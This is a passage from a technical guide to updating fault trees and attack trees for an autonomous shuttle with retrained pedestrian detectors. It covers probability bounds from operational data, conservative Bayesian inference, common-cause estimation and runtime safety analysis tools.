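Joint revision would start when the developers add the map to the architecture model and connect it to the braking software. The rules would recommend recording an error for the map and creating a basic event called "wrong map suppresses the detection". The analyst would have to choose the tree and the gate for that event.

The gate is easy to get wrong. The map is a third source of information about what is in the street, so it might look like a backup for the two detectors, as the extra sensors were for the crane. If the analyst put it under the same AND gate, the total would be:

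0.001 × 0.0003 + 0.00001 = 0.0000103

The correct total is 0.00131, about 127 times as high. Judging by the wrong tree, the map would appear to have made the shuttle nearly a hundred times safer than release 2. If the developers stored the map as a settings file within the braking software, the architecture model might show no new component, in which case no rule would apply.

**Regeneration** would require a new description of the braking software, because it has a new input. Before the map, the description was:

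no brake command = camera reports no person AND lidar reports no person

With the map, it becomes:

no brake command = (camera reports no person AND lidar reports no person) OR map wrongly marks a poster

The software would then put the map in the right place automatically. The engineers would also have to revise the description of needless braking, which now happens only if a detector reports a person who isn't there *and* the map doesn't mark the spot. The two regenerated trees would show the map's benefits and drawbacks, which the operator needs to know before deciding whether to keep it.

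Paul's method would list the map as a new entry point in the attack tree, add the threats that its database holds for that type of target, and account for who can edit the map. The analyst would still have to add the staged street scenes by hand, because they are attacks on the training process.

**Inference from data** would need records that show when the map suppressed a detection and whether a real person was there. At a probability of 0.0003, the team could expect the map to suppress the detection of a real person three times in 10,000 encounters, and would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one such case. With the rest of the tree fixed, the search could then place the map under the OR gate. But in each of those cases the shuttle would have failed to brake for somebody, so the team should collect the records in simulation or with a safety driver on board.

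Anomaly-detection software might miss the problem, just as a drift monitor would, because release 3 ignores detections at posters as part of normal operation.

Regenerating the tree is the best way to account for the map if the team has a system model and keeps it current. A team without one can use joint revision with a simpler architecture diagram. Operating data are more useful for checking the tree than for building it, because if the shuttle fails to brake in an encounter where no cut set applies, the tree must be incomplete.

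The team should compare the minimal cut sets from before and after the revision, whichever method it uses. For release 3, the new list should contain "wrong map suppresses the detection" as a set with one member. If a new component appears in none of the sets, the analyst should be able to explain why, as with the factory's sensor for black plastic pieces. If an old set has disappeared, somebody should be able to name the change that removed it.

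## Re-estimating probabilities and attack scores

Once the poster map is under the right gate, its leaf still needs a value, as does every leaf affected by retraining. For the brakes, an engineer can use a failure rate from thousands of identical parts. A detector that the developers retrained last week has no such history, so the engineer has to estimate its value from tests and the few encounters since the release.

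### What counts as one trial

In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) assess a monitor that can overrule a vehicle's driving software. They count each decision by the monitor as one trial, not each camera image or lidar reading. The shuttle's tree uses a larger unit, the encounter, so its team has to combine the decisions in each encounter into a single result that records whether the detector reported the person in time.

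Rates per hour take more care to convert, because the result depends on how long a fault lasts before somebody finds it. If the brakes fail 2.5 times in a million hours and staff test them every eight hours, a fault lasts four hours on average, so the brakes are out of order in about 0.0000025 × 4 = 0.00001 of encounters. If staff tested the same brakes only once a week, the leaf's value would be 21 times as high.

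To re-estimate a leaf later, the team needs a log of the model version, configuration and driving conditions for each trial. It also needs to know the correct decision in each trial, which can be hard to establish. If the shuttle doesn't brake, what happens next usually shows whether it should have. If it does brake, the absence of a collision doesn't prove there was any danger, so someone has to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't. Salako and Muhammad also show that the type of failure matters, because an assessor who tries to read a log cautiously can still arrive at a dangerously optimistic claim if the log mixes missed dangers with false alarms.

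### The bound after n clean trials

Suppose both detectors miss a person with probability p in each encounter, independently of other encounters. The chance of n encounters in a row without a joint miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that such a record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. To show a joint miss rate below 0.0002, the figure in the release 1 tree, the shuttle therefore needs about 15,000 encounters without a joint miss. With one joint miss, the bound is about 4.7/n and the requirement rises to nearly 24,000 encounters. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), an autonomous vehicle would need 275 million miles without a death to match human drivers in the United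 States, and the same rule gives that figure.

Here, "95 per cent confidence" has its classical meaning, which is that if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of a clean record would be at most 5 per cent. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below the bound. Calculating that probability requires an assumption, made before the test, about how likely different rates are.

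A pair of detectors that only just meets the target will usually fail this test. A pair whose true joint miss rate is 0.0001, half the limit, has a 22 per cent chance of completing 15,000 encounters without a joint miss. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74 per cent.

A clean record also covers only the conditions in which the shuttle collected it. If 2 per cent of the 15,000 encounters took place in fog, the shuttle met 300 people in fog, and the bound for fog alone is 3 ÷ 300 = 0.01. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, therefore estimates a separate rate for each operating condition and weights it by how often the condition occurs:

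P(failure) = sum over all conditions of P(condition) × P(failure given that condition)

In Popov's constructed examples, a single pooled rate could make predictions too optimistic, even with the conservative methods described below. With separate rates, the forecast was sometimes more pessimistic after accident-free driving than before it. This can happen if, for instance, the assessor learns from the driving that difficult conditions are more common than assumed.

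The derivation also assumes that encounters are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines this assumption for software tests in general. If the shuttle meets the same 500 commuters every morning, 15,000 encounters are much weaker evidence about strangers than the formula implies.

### A shuttle that never collects enough evidence

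With 5,000 encounters a week, the shuttle would reach the 0.0002 bound after three weeks without a failure. If the developers retrain the detectors every week and the count of encounters restarts each time, the bound never gets below 3 ÷ 5,000 = 0.0006.

The individual detectors are much easier to assess because they miss people more often. A week's driving should contain about 25 camera misses, enough to estimate the camera's miss rate at roughly 0.003 to 0.007. The team can therefore update both detector leaves every Monday, but it will still know very little about the AND gate above them.

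Retraining every three weeks would solve the problem without extra testing. The team could also run each new pair of detectors on old sensor recordings, if the developers have never used those recordings to train or choose between models. The only other option is to count some of the old model's record as evidence for the new one.

### Pooling and discounting

The simplest way to do that is to pool the encounters and ignore the retraining, which assumes that the failure rate has stayed the same. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, is much stricter. According to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, it accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. They consider this too strict, since small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability,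 but acknowledge that it is hard to say how much evidence an old record still provides.

A discount is a compromise in which each old encounter counts as a fraction w of a new one. If the team applies it at every weekly retraining, the total evidence levels off at

5,000 × (1 + w + w² + …) = 5,000 ÷ (1 − w)

To hold the bound at 0.0002, this total has to be 15,000, so w must be two thirds. The team cannot tell from the shuttle's data whether two thirds of last week's evidence still applies after retraining. Discounting the old evidence is a reasonable way to decide what to test next, but it is weak support for a safety claim unless the team can justify w.

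### Conservative Bayesian inference

Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop, Xingyu Zhao and others have developed *conservative Bayesian inference*, which makes such assumptions explicit. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution describing the assessor's beliefs about the failure rate before the test. With few or no failures in the data, the result depends heavily on the prior, and assessors can rarely justify its whole shape. In the conservative method, they state only the beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable result.

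Suppose an assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than a strict engineering goal ε, and wants to claim that it is below a looser limit p. After n clean trials, the worst case is a system that either only just meets ε or is only just worse than p. Ignoring the tiny lower limit that Zhao and colleagues also place on the failure rate, the confidence in the claim is then:

c = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

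In Zhao and colleagues' example, the goal is a vehicle a hundred times safer than human drivers, and the claim is that it is at least as safe as they are. Reaching 95 per cent confidence in that claim takes 69 million clean miles if θ = 0.9, which is a quarter of the classical requirement, and 476 million if θ = 0.1.

For a new version of the vehicle, they add φ, the assessor's confidence that it is no worse than the old one. If the old version has driven 69 million clean miles, the new version needs none of its own when φ is 1, about 19 million when φ is 0.99, and about 170 million when φ is 0.8. The last figure is higher than the old version's requirement because the assessor had 90 per cent confidence that the old version met the strict goal, but can rely only on the comparison for the new one.

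An extremely long clean record for the old version can even make the new one harder to approve. The stated beliefs allow for the old version being exceptionally good and the new one not, and every further clean mile makes this more likely. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove this effect by assuming *unconditional improvement*, the stronger belief that the new version is no worse than the old with probability φ, whatever the old version's failure rate was. When the old version has a very long clean record, their result is the formula above with φ in place of θ and only the new version's trials counted in n.

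*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cautions that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim, set of data, statistical model and set of beliefs. A team that needs an average failure rate for its tree should not reuse the worst-case prior for a 95 per cent bound. Zhao and colleagues show that doing so makes the estimate too optimistic.

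### Worked example: retraining after a clean record

Suppose the shuttle's developers have repaired the weakness that both detectors shared, and the repaired pair has since covered 50,000 encounters without a joint miss. They then retrain it. The team wants 95 per cent confidence that the new joint miss rate is below 0.0002, with an engineering goal of 0.00002. It also has some prior confidence, lower than φ, that each version meets the goal. Treating the old record as long enough for the formula to apply, the retrained pair needs this many clean encounters:

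| Confidence that retraining did no harm (φ) | Clean encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 4,150 |
| 0.8 | 8,650 |
| 0.5 | 16,350 |

Less than a week of driving is enough if φ = 0.9, but if φ = 0.5, it would be quicker to ignore the old record and collect 15,000 new encounters.

The result therefore depends on the assumption that, however good the pair was before, retraining leaves it no worse with probability φ. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues apply this assumption to changes such as an added safety monitor, where the new system should fail only in situations in which the old one also failed. Retraining doesn't guarantee this, because a new model can get cases wrong that the old one got right. They also allow an assessor to base the belief on an analysis of the two designs, for example by fault tree. The out-of-date tree for release 2 showed a three-and-a-half-fold improvement,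 so an assessor who trusted it might have chosen φ = 0.95 and skipped the test. With φ = 0.9, the test of 4,150 encounters would very probably have exposed the problem, because at the true joint miss rate of 0.001 the chance of seeing no joint miss is less than 2 per cent.

Past retrainings are a better basis for φ. A common rule estimates the chance of success as (successes + 1) ÷ (attempts + 2), which gives 0.9 after eight retrainings that did no harm. But the team needs good evidence that each of the eight did no harm, so the method saves less testing than the table suggests.

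*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a vehicle that moves from winter to summer driving with its software unchanged. In this example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, even with 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous. The paper leaves software changes to future work. None of these studies checked its predictions on a real model before and after retraining, so an assessor should treat φ as a judgement that needs justifying and calculate the result for several values of φ.

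### Measuring a shared failure

After an update, the team uses the joint test to measure how often the camera detector misses, how often the lidar detector misses, and how often both miss. The team can enter this overlap in the tree in two ways.

One option is to use a conditional probability, such as the lidar's miss rate of 0.2 among people the camera missed in release 2. This doesn't require explaining why the detectors fail together. But with only five joint misses in 5,000 encounters, the true joint miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.0003 to 0.0023.

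The other is a common-cause event with its own leaf. If a and b are the two miss rates and J is the joint miss rate, the probability of the common cause is

c = (J − ab) ÷ (1 − a − b + J)

For the shuttle, c = (0.001 − 0.00005) ÷ 0.986, or about 0.00096, the figure in the redrawn tree. The formula assumes that everything outside the common cause is independent. Hardware engineers often use a shortcut, the *beta factor*, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. Here it would be 0.00096 ÷ 0.005, or 19 per cent of the camera's misses. A beta factor from a hardware handbook would not help estimate this number, because it describes different parts with different causes of failure.

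A common-cause leaf is worth the extra work once the team knows the cause. For the shuttle, the leaf's probability is the product of two measurable values. People in wheelchairs account for 0.4 per cent of encounters, and in 24 per cent of those encounters, neither detector recognises the person. If a new route past a hospital raised the share of wheelchair users to 4 per cent, the analyst could change that value and get a shared failure rate of 0.0096. The conditional probability of 0.2 would be badly wrong on this route, where the lidar would miss about 71 per cent of the people the camera missed.

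Splitting the cause also reduces the amount of testing needed. Suppose the developers add wheelchair recordings to the training data, and the new detectors pass 400 staged encounters with wheelchair users without a joint miss. The bound for those encounters is 3 ÷ 400 = 0.0075, so on the old route the weakness contributes at most 0.004 × 0.0075 = 0.00003. Showing the same thing with ordinary traffic would take 100,000 encounters. But the staged test doesn't cover causes nobody has thought of, so the team still needs the joint test in normal traffic, even if the two channels have different designs. *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Software-based Systems* notes that diversity seems to improve reliability without making a specific system easier to assess.

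The same problem arises when a learned component has a conventional safety monitor behind it. It is tempting to test the two separately and multiply:

accident rate = rate of dangerous situations × (1 − coverage)

*Coverage* is the share of dangerous situations in which the monitor prevents the accident. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, measured it in a simulated car. They saved the car's neural-network driver at several stages of training and drove each version through the same scenarios until it crashed or arrived. They then replayed the recorded trips with a lidar-based monitor that could brake in the last two seconds. More training sometimes lowered the monitor's coverage, because the monitor couldn't handle the dangerous situations that remained. Training could also make the driver on its own safer while making the whole car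 less safe.

In an invented example, a driver that causes 10 dangerous situations per 1,000 hours, paired with a monitor with 90 per cent coverage, has one accident per 1,000 hours. If retraining halves the dangerous situations but coverage falls to 70 per cent, the rate rises to 1.5. The study used a deliberately immature driver in simulation, so it shows that the effect exists but not how common it is. The existence of the effect is enough reason to re-measure a monitor's leaf whenever the model it monitors changes, even if the monitor itself has not changed.

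### Using importance measures to choose tests

No team can retest every leaf equally well after each update. *Importance measures* show which leaves the total depends on. Two are common in fault-tree work:

- *Birnbaum importance* is P(top event if the leaf happens) − P(top event if it does not). It shows how far the total moves when the leaf's probability changes.
- *Fussell–Vesely importance* is roughly the share of the total that comes from minimal cut sets containing the leaf.

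When a leaf's value is trustworthy, its Fussell–Vesely importance shows whether improving it would reduce the risk much. After an update this measure can mislead, because it depends on the leaf's old value. The brakes account for less than 1 per cent of the release 3 total, but their Birnbaum importance is almost 1, since a brake fault is enough to cause the top event on its own. If an update to the brake software raised their failure probability to 0.001, they would become one of the two largest risks.

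A leaf's Birnbaum importance doesn't depend on the leaf's own value. Multiplying the importance by the width of that value's plausible range shows how much uncertainty the leaf adds to the total. The table gives the results for release 3 after one typical week of 5,000 encounters, using 95 per cent ranges for the first four leaves and a guessed range of a factor of three either way for the brakes.

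| Leaf | Plausible range | Birnbaum importance | Uncertainty added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither detector recognises a person in a wheelchair | 0.09 to 0.49 | 0.004 | 0.0016 |
| Wrong map suppresses a detection | 0.00005 to 0.0014 | 1 | 0.0014 |
| Other camera misses | 0.0024 to 0.0062 | 0.009 | 0.00003 |
| Other lidar misses | 0.0066 to 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.00002 |
| Brake fault | 0.000003 to 0.00003 | 1 | 0.00003 |

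The next hours of testing should go to wheelchair users and the map. Further tests of the camera's ordinary misses would refine a familiar number but add little to what is known about the shuttle. The ranking holds only for this tree, so the analyst should recalculate it after every structural change. It also can't identify leaves missing from the tree.

### Revising risk from operational counts

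Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, trace the effect of a revised value through to the accident. Their example is an aircraft that taxis itself using a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. The accident is running off the side of the runway. They use a bow-tie diagram, which runs from causes through a hazard to consequences, with barriers between them. Its calculation resembles a fault tree's in that each barrier has a probability of working.

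One barrier switches off the neural network when its position estimate can't be trusted. In 32 flight tests it worked 24 times, so its starting value is 24 ÷ 32 = 0.75. The operator then relaxes the rule so that the network stays on longer, and the barrier fails in 4 of the next 10 taxi operations. Denney and Pai add the counts together:

(24 + 6) ÷ (32 + 10) = 0.714

They also raise the probability that the runway markings are obscured, from 0.05 to 0.067, because the barrier must have been needed in the four operations in which it failed. Carrying both values through the diagram raises the accident probability from about 0.000016 to 0.000024, a *risk ratio* of 1.49. The accident stays in the same official risk category, so a team that looked only at categories would see no change. When the operator in the example also delays emergency braking, the probability rises to 0.00024, about 15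 times the starting value, and exceeds the safety target, possibly without any aircraft having left the runway.

This example clearly shows how small concessions add up, but its numbers are illustrative and its counting is open to question. The 32 tests describe the barrier before the rule changed, so pooling them with the 10 new operations, which alone give 0.6, hides part of the decline. Denney and Pai also count all 10 operations as trials of the barrier, although they count the markings as obscured in only four. If the barrier was needed only those four times, it failed every time, and the pooled value should be 24 ÷ 36 = 0.67.

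Their prototype passes on only the average of each estimate, so the accident probability doesn't reflect the uncertainty from ten operations. They also keep the diagram's structure fixed and don't retrain the network. For the shuttle, this approach would suit a change in how often people appear in fog, but not the arrival of the poster map.

### Reacting quickly to bad news

Pooling counts has another drawback: after thousands of successes, a few failures barely move the average. Herd and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, designed an update that reacts at once. *Subjective logic* divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r observations in favour and s against,

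belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

They applied it to a detector of traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before deployment, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106. These counts give a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001 in the claim that the detector performs well enough. They then added some uncertainty by hand, because the test data might not be good enough to justify such precision.

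Herd and colleagues propose a rule that deliberately departs from Bayesian updating so that violations lower the expected value more. In a driving simulator, a monitor checked the detector in windows of ten frames and counted a frame as a violation if the detector missed at least half of the nearby cones. A window with no violations adds to belief and reduces uncertainty, while a window with violations also moves belief directly to disbelief, in proportion to their number. Under ordinary counting, a window with five violations would lower the expected value only from 0.956 to 0.954. In the simulations of the proposed rule, belief fell after violations and recovered slowly.

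The result can serve as an alarm but not as a leaf value. A belief of 0.9 that the detector is good enough doesn't mean that it misses one cone in ten, so an AND gate can't use that belief as a failure probability. The counts before deployment are also of single cones, while those afterwards are of whole frames. Herd and colleagues assume that the windows are independent, though neighbouring windows often show the same scene. Their monitor also gets the position of every cone from the simulator. The shuttle's team could use such an alarm to decide when to re-measure the camera's miss rate, if it had another way to establish what the camera should have detected.

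### Why attack scores need different treatment

The attack tree can't be updated in the same way, by counting incidents and applying the 3/n bound, because the bound depends on the next trial being like the previous ones. An attacker who learns of a weakness will look for ways to exploit it, whereas the number of people using wheelchairs doesn't depend on how well a detector recognises them. If nobody stages a misleading street scene in 15,000 encounters, that may be because nobody has thought of it, and the record will be worthless once someone publishes instructions.

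Attackers also respond to defences. Fixing the shared weakness removes the accidents it caused without making other accidents more likely. But if the developers block attacks through the fleet's recordings, which cost $7,000 in release 3, an attacker with a budget of $80,000 can bribe a labeller instead. Setting the blocked branch's probability to zero and leaving the others unchanged would therefore overstate the benefit, because bribery has become more likely.

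Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. If testers find that an attack succeeds in 1 per cent of attempts, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts without being noticed has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Even if every attack fails in testing, the result covers only the attacks that the testers tried, and a determined attacker will look for others.

There are reasonable arguments for using probabilities anyway. An attack-fault tree needs a common unit to weigh attacks against accidents, and so does a manager who has to divide a budget between them. Automated attacks on large numbers of similar targets can also be regular enough to count, which is the basis for scores that predict whether attackers will exploit a known software flaw. Neither argument produces data on a rare, deliberate attack against one shuttle operator. The sensible compromise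 is to separate two questions:

P(successful attack) = P(someone attempts it) × P(success given an attempt)

Testers can measure the second factor for a named attack on the current model, subject to the limits above. The first factor depends on potential attackers' aims and their other options, and a year without recorded attacks is poor evidence about either.

### Ranges, rankings and probabilities

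Ranges are often the most honest way to give attack costs. Suppose the analyst estimates that the attack through the fleet costs 4 to 30, bribing a labeller 50 to 150, and breaking into the vehicle 60 to 200. The fleet attack is the cheapest wherever the true costs fall within these ranges, but either of the other two could be second. If stricter checks on new recordings raised the cost of the fleet attack to between 40 and 120, all three ranges would overlap and the cheapest attack would cost between 40 and 120. The analyst could no longer tell which branch was weakest, and a published ranking that named one would be misleading.

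| Form | What it is good for | How it goes wrong after an update |
|---|---|---|
| Range of costs | Showing whether the cheapest attack is clear or in doubt | A new route to the goal can cost less than the whole range |
| Ranking | Deciding which branch to examine first | The order can stay the same while the weakest branch becomes much cheaper |
| Probability of success per attempt | Comparing defences against a named attack | The value belongs to the old model, and attackers may have changed their methods |
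| Probability of an attempt | Adding attacks to accidents in a single total | A new weakness or a new defence can change what attackers choose to do |

CVSS scores behave mostly like a coarse ranking, so adding them to failure probabilities makes no sense.

When a decision does need attacks and accidents on the same scale, the analyst can calculate how probable an attack would have to be to add as much risk as the accidental causes. Suppose tests show that a model trained on staged scenes would add 0.01 to the shuttle's chance of failing to brake in an encounter. Accidental causes contribute 0.00131 in release 3. The attack would match them if the probability that the fleet is running a corrupted model reached 0.00131 ÷ 0.01, or about 13 per cent. Nobody can say whether the actual probability is 2 per cent or 4, but people who know the operator's data checks and likely attackers can often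 agree on whether it is above or below 13.

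## Recomputing the tree while the system adapts

An analyst has days or weeks to re-estimate the shuttle's tree after a release. But when the shuttle switches off its camera in a downpour, its chance of failing to brake for someone immediately rises nearly eightfold. A configurable fault tree covers this case because the designers foresaw it. For configurations that nobody listed in advance, software has to build or recalculate the tree while the system runs.

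Software can recompute the tree before or after the system changes. Doing it beforehand can prevent a dangerous configuration, but the software has to know which configurations could come next. If it waits until after the change, it can analyse the actual configuration, but the system runs at an unknown risk until the result arrives. Most of the research concerns changes to components and connections in conventional systems, so applying it to learned components relies largely on inference.

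### Blocking a change before it happens

Priesterjahn, Heinzemann and colleagues (2012), in *Runtime Safety Analysis for Safe Reconfiguration*, consider cars that form a convoy on the motorway to reduce air resistance. Cars from different manufacturers may meet for the first time on the road, so nobody can have drawn a fault tree for the pair. Each car therefore carries failure models of its components, much like component fault trees, and sends them to one car that does the analysis for the whole convoy:

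1. Work out every configuration that the convoy could reach within a fixed number of changes.
2. Connect the failure models for each configuration and calculate the probability of each hazard.
3. Multiply each probability by the severity of the resulting accident to get the risk.
4. Block any change that leads to a configuration with a risk above the limit.

In their example, the first car has two speed sensors, each with a failure probability of 0.00005. A wrong reading from either one gives the car a wrong speed, so the hazard has a probability of about 0.0001. The second car's sensors are ten times as likely to fail, which makes its figure 0.001. In a convoy, the first car also uses the second car's speed data:

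1 − (1 − 0.0001) × (1 − 0.001) ≈ 0.0011

The second car carries four passengers, which gives a severity of 4 and a risk of 0.0044. The limit is 0.0005, so the software blocks the convoy. (The paper misprints the probability as 0.011, but this doesn't affect the decision.) But the second car already has a risk of 0.004 when it drives alone, eight times the limit, so blocking the convoy protects the first car but not the passengers in the second.

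The software saves a lot of work by treating identical configurations as one. A system with six on-off switches has 1,296 possible sequences of four changes, but they pass through only 57 different configurations.

Some changes must go ahead whatever the risk, such as the reaction to a failed part. Engineers mark the changes that the software may block. Before each marked change, the software checks every configuration that could follow, up to the next marked change, and blocks the change if any of them is unsafe. The shuttle can't refuse to switch off a blinded camera, for instance, so its software would have to block an earlier decision, such as leaving a stop when heavy rain is forecast.

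Priesterjahn (2013), in *Analyzing Self-healing Operations in Mechatronic Systems*, applies the idea to small driverless rail vehicles that can repair themselves by changing their configuration. In an example with illustrative figures, a hazard has a probability of 0.278, above the limit of 0.2. Disconnecting a faulty distance sensor in time lowers the probability to 0.198. Forming a convoy with an unfamiliar vehicle, whose GPS sensor can also cause the hazard, would raise it back to 0.278 even though the repair works as well as before, so the software blocks the convoy.

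With learned components, the weak point would be the failure models that the vehicles exchange. Two cars might use detectors from the same supplier, and their failure models would include each detector's miss rate but not the fact that the detectors shared training data. An analysis that relied on one car to notice what the other missed would then repeat the mistake of release 2.

### Choosing a response afterwards

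*A Runtime Safety Analysis Concept for Open Adaptive Systems* (Kabir, Sorokos and colleagues, 2019) is also about convoys, but the software it describes estimates the state a vehicle is already in and recommends a response. It uses a Bayesian network instead of a fault tree. At design time, engineers list the possible states, choose an action for each, and build the network. On the road, the network updates its estimate using the vehicle's own data and data from others.

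The example has six states. In the first, the following vehicle is within the speed limit and at a safe distance. In four others, it is driving too fast, too close or both, and has to slow down or stop. In the last, it can't verify its speed or distance, so it leaves the cooperative mode and uses ordinary adaptive cruise control, which relies only on the vehicle's own equipment.

Uncertain inputs make the state uncertain too. In one case the network gave a probability of 53 per cent for the safe state, 26 per cent for the state in which the vehicle can't verify its safety, and about 20 per cent for the rest. Kabir and colleagues pick the most probable state, so the vehicle carries on as before. This is a poor rule when some states are much more dangerous than others, because there is a nearly 50 per cent chance that the vehicle should have done something else. A safer rule would weigh each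 state by the harm a wrong response could cause.

Kabir and colleagues also assume that engineers can foresee every state at design time and that only the current state is unknown. A retrained detector with a new weakness would violate this assumption.

*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) adds a learned traffic-sign classifier to the same kind of network. A monitor called SafeML compares each image with the training images separately in the red, green and blue channels. For each channel, it calculates a p-value, which is the chance of a difference at least this large if the image came from the same source as the training data. If any p-value is 0.01 or lower, the vehicle treats the reading as unreliable and can fall back on cruise control. With well-calibrated p-values, this rule would reject up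 to 3 per cent of ordinary images.

They tried the method in a simulated convoy and did not focus on real-time performance. The method is useful because it includes the failure of a learned component as a separate part of the calculation. After retraining, however, the monitor needs the new training images as its reference. It also detects unfamiliar images rather than wrong answers. In release 2, the shuttle's detectors miss people in wheelchairs on ordinary streets, and a comparison of colours would probably not flag those scenes as unusual.

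### Leaves fed by live data

A leaf can contain a small model instead of a fixed number. *SafeDrones* (Aslansefat, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to evaluate the reliability of drones in real time. Its documentation describes models for the propulsion, battery and processor. The propulsion model is a Markov model, which lists the possible states of a set of motors and the rates at which it moves between them. The battery model's inputs include charge level and wear, and the processor model uses temperature and workload. The output is a failure probability and a *mean time to failure*, the average time until failure.

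Aslansefat (2023), in *Addressing Complexity and Intelligence in Systems Dependability Evaluation*, presents this as a way to evaluate fault trees and Markov models at runtime, for systems such as drone swarms that engineers can't analyse completely at design time. The thesis draws on the Arrhenius equation, which relates the rate of a process to temperature:

rate = A × e^(−E/kT)

T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant, and A and E depend on the part. With an E of 0.7 electronvolts, a typical assumption for electronics, a processor that warms from 50 to 70 °C becomes about four times as likely to fail in the next hour. A tree with a fixed failure rate at that leaf would not reflect this increase.

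The shuttle could do something similar with a visibility sensor. Its tree assumes fog in 2 per cent of encounters. When the sensor reports fog, the software can set that leaf to 1, and the camera's own misses rise to about 0.102. If fog doesn't affect the lidar, the total becomes:

0.00096 + (0.102 × 0.00904) + 0.0003 + 0.00001 ≈ 0.0022

The shuttle could slow down in response. But the calculation also uses a miss rate of 0.10 in fog, which comes from tests of the release 2 detector. After retraining, that rate would be out of date even though the visibility reading would still be live, because live data keep a leaf current only if they measure what changed.

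### SAFT-GT on a quadcopter

*Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* describes SAFT-GT, a toolchain that rebuilds attack-fault trees while a system is running. The researchers tried it on a quadcopter in the laboratory. A control computer sends the quadcopter its next points over Wi-Fi and corrects its path as position data come in. The software consists of separate programs, called nodes, that exchange messages. A control loop monitors the nodes, analyses the situation, plans any changes and carries them out, for example by switching from a mission to a flight home.

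After a reconfiguration, SAFT-GT goes through these steps:

1. **Read the data flows.** A program asks the running system which nodes exchange messages. It found 21 nodes and 43 message channels.
2. **Read the software dependencies.** The toolchain checks which files the running programs have open and identifies the libraries and their versions. It found 265 dependencies.
3. **Match known vulnerabilities.** It looks for the software in a public database with about 272,400 entries. There were 77 matches.
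4. **Generate attack trees.** The matches produced 11 small trees.
5. **Attach them to fault trees.** Safety experts draw the fault trees by hand and mark the events that an attack could also cause. Ready-made fragments supply the steps between the event and the vulnerability.
6. **Calculate the mean time to failure.** The toolchain converts the combined tree into a dynamic fault tree and passes it to Storm, a program that analyses such models.
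7. **Return the result to the control loop,** which can use it to plan the next change.

One of the matches was a flaw in a messaging library that lets an attacker flood a device with traffic. The hand-drawn tree has an event for lost messages, and only attacks with a high impact on availability can be attached to it. This flaw has such an impact, so its branch goes under that event.

The largest hand-drawn tree, for injuring a person, grew from 33 nodes to 1,845, too many to reasonably maintain by hand. Some of the growth probably comes from false matches, because the researchers searched the database's text as well as its product names and kept doubtful results to test the toolchain on large trees.

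A full run for this tree took about 860 seconds:

| Step | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Reading the data flows | 5 |
| Reading the dependencies | 274 |
| Searching for vulnerabilities and generating attack trees | 553 |
| Building the combined tree | 22 |
| Converting it and calculating the mean time to failure | 4 |

The search took nearly two thirds of the time, and the fault-tree calculation took almost none. The computers had desktop processors from 2012, so current ones would be faster. The toolchain can also reuse earlier results, so a new run takes less than ten minutes if only the vulnerability database has changed.

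Seven experts assessed SAFT-GT in a two-hour workshop. Six rated the overall approach relevant or very relevant, but only one rated it applicable, and the other six were neutral on applicability. All seven were researchers and none of them used the toolchain, so the workshop is weak evidence about its value in practice.

### From an exploit-prediction score to a rate

An attack leaf needs a rate before Storm can calculate anything. SAFT-GT takes it from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a known vulnerability within a certain period. The toolchain assumes that the rate λ is constant and that the period is 30 days:

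1 − e^(−λ × 30 days) = score

λ = −ln(1 − score) ÷ 30 days

On average, a score of 0.1 gives 0.0035 exploitations per day, or one every 285 days, and a score of 0.5 gives one every 43 days.

Elsewhere, the same paper defines the score as the probability of exploitation within 12 months of disclosure. With that period, a score of 0.1 would mean one exploitation every nine and a half years. Anyone who uses the formula has to check which period their scores cover.

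The score also covers exploitation anywhere in the world. It doesn't estimate whether somebody will attack this quadcopter or whether the attack would succeed. The constant rate is another simplification, as the researchers acknowledge, because interest in a vulnerability can fall after a patch or change with attackers' incentives.

Mismatched units can cause a bigger error than any of these. In an excerpt from a generated tree, a damaged rotor has a rate of 0.7, copied from an illustrative probability in the fault tree, while the attack rates are per second. If the rotor's rate were also per second, the rotor would break after 1.4 seconds on average, and an attack rate of 0.00000004 per second would make no visible difference to the result. A team has to convert every leaf's value to the same unit before combining them.

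### Reading the mean time to failure

If any one of several events causes the top event, and each has a constant rate, then:

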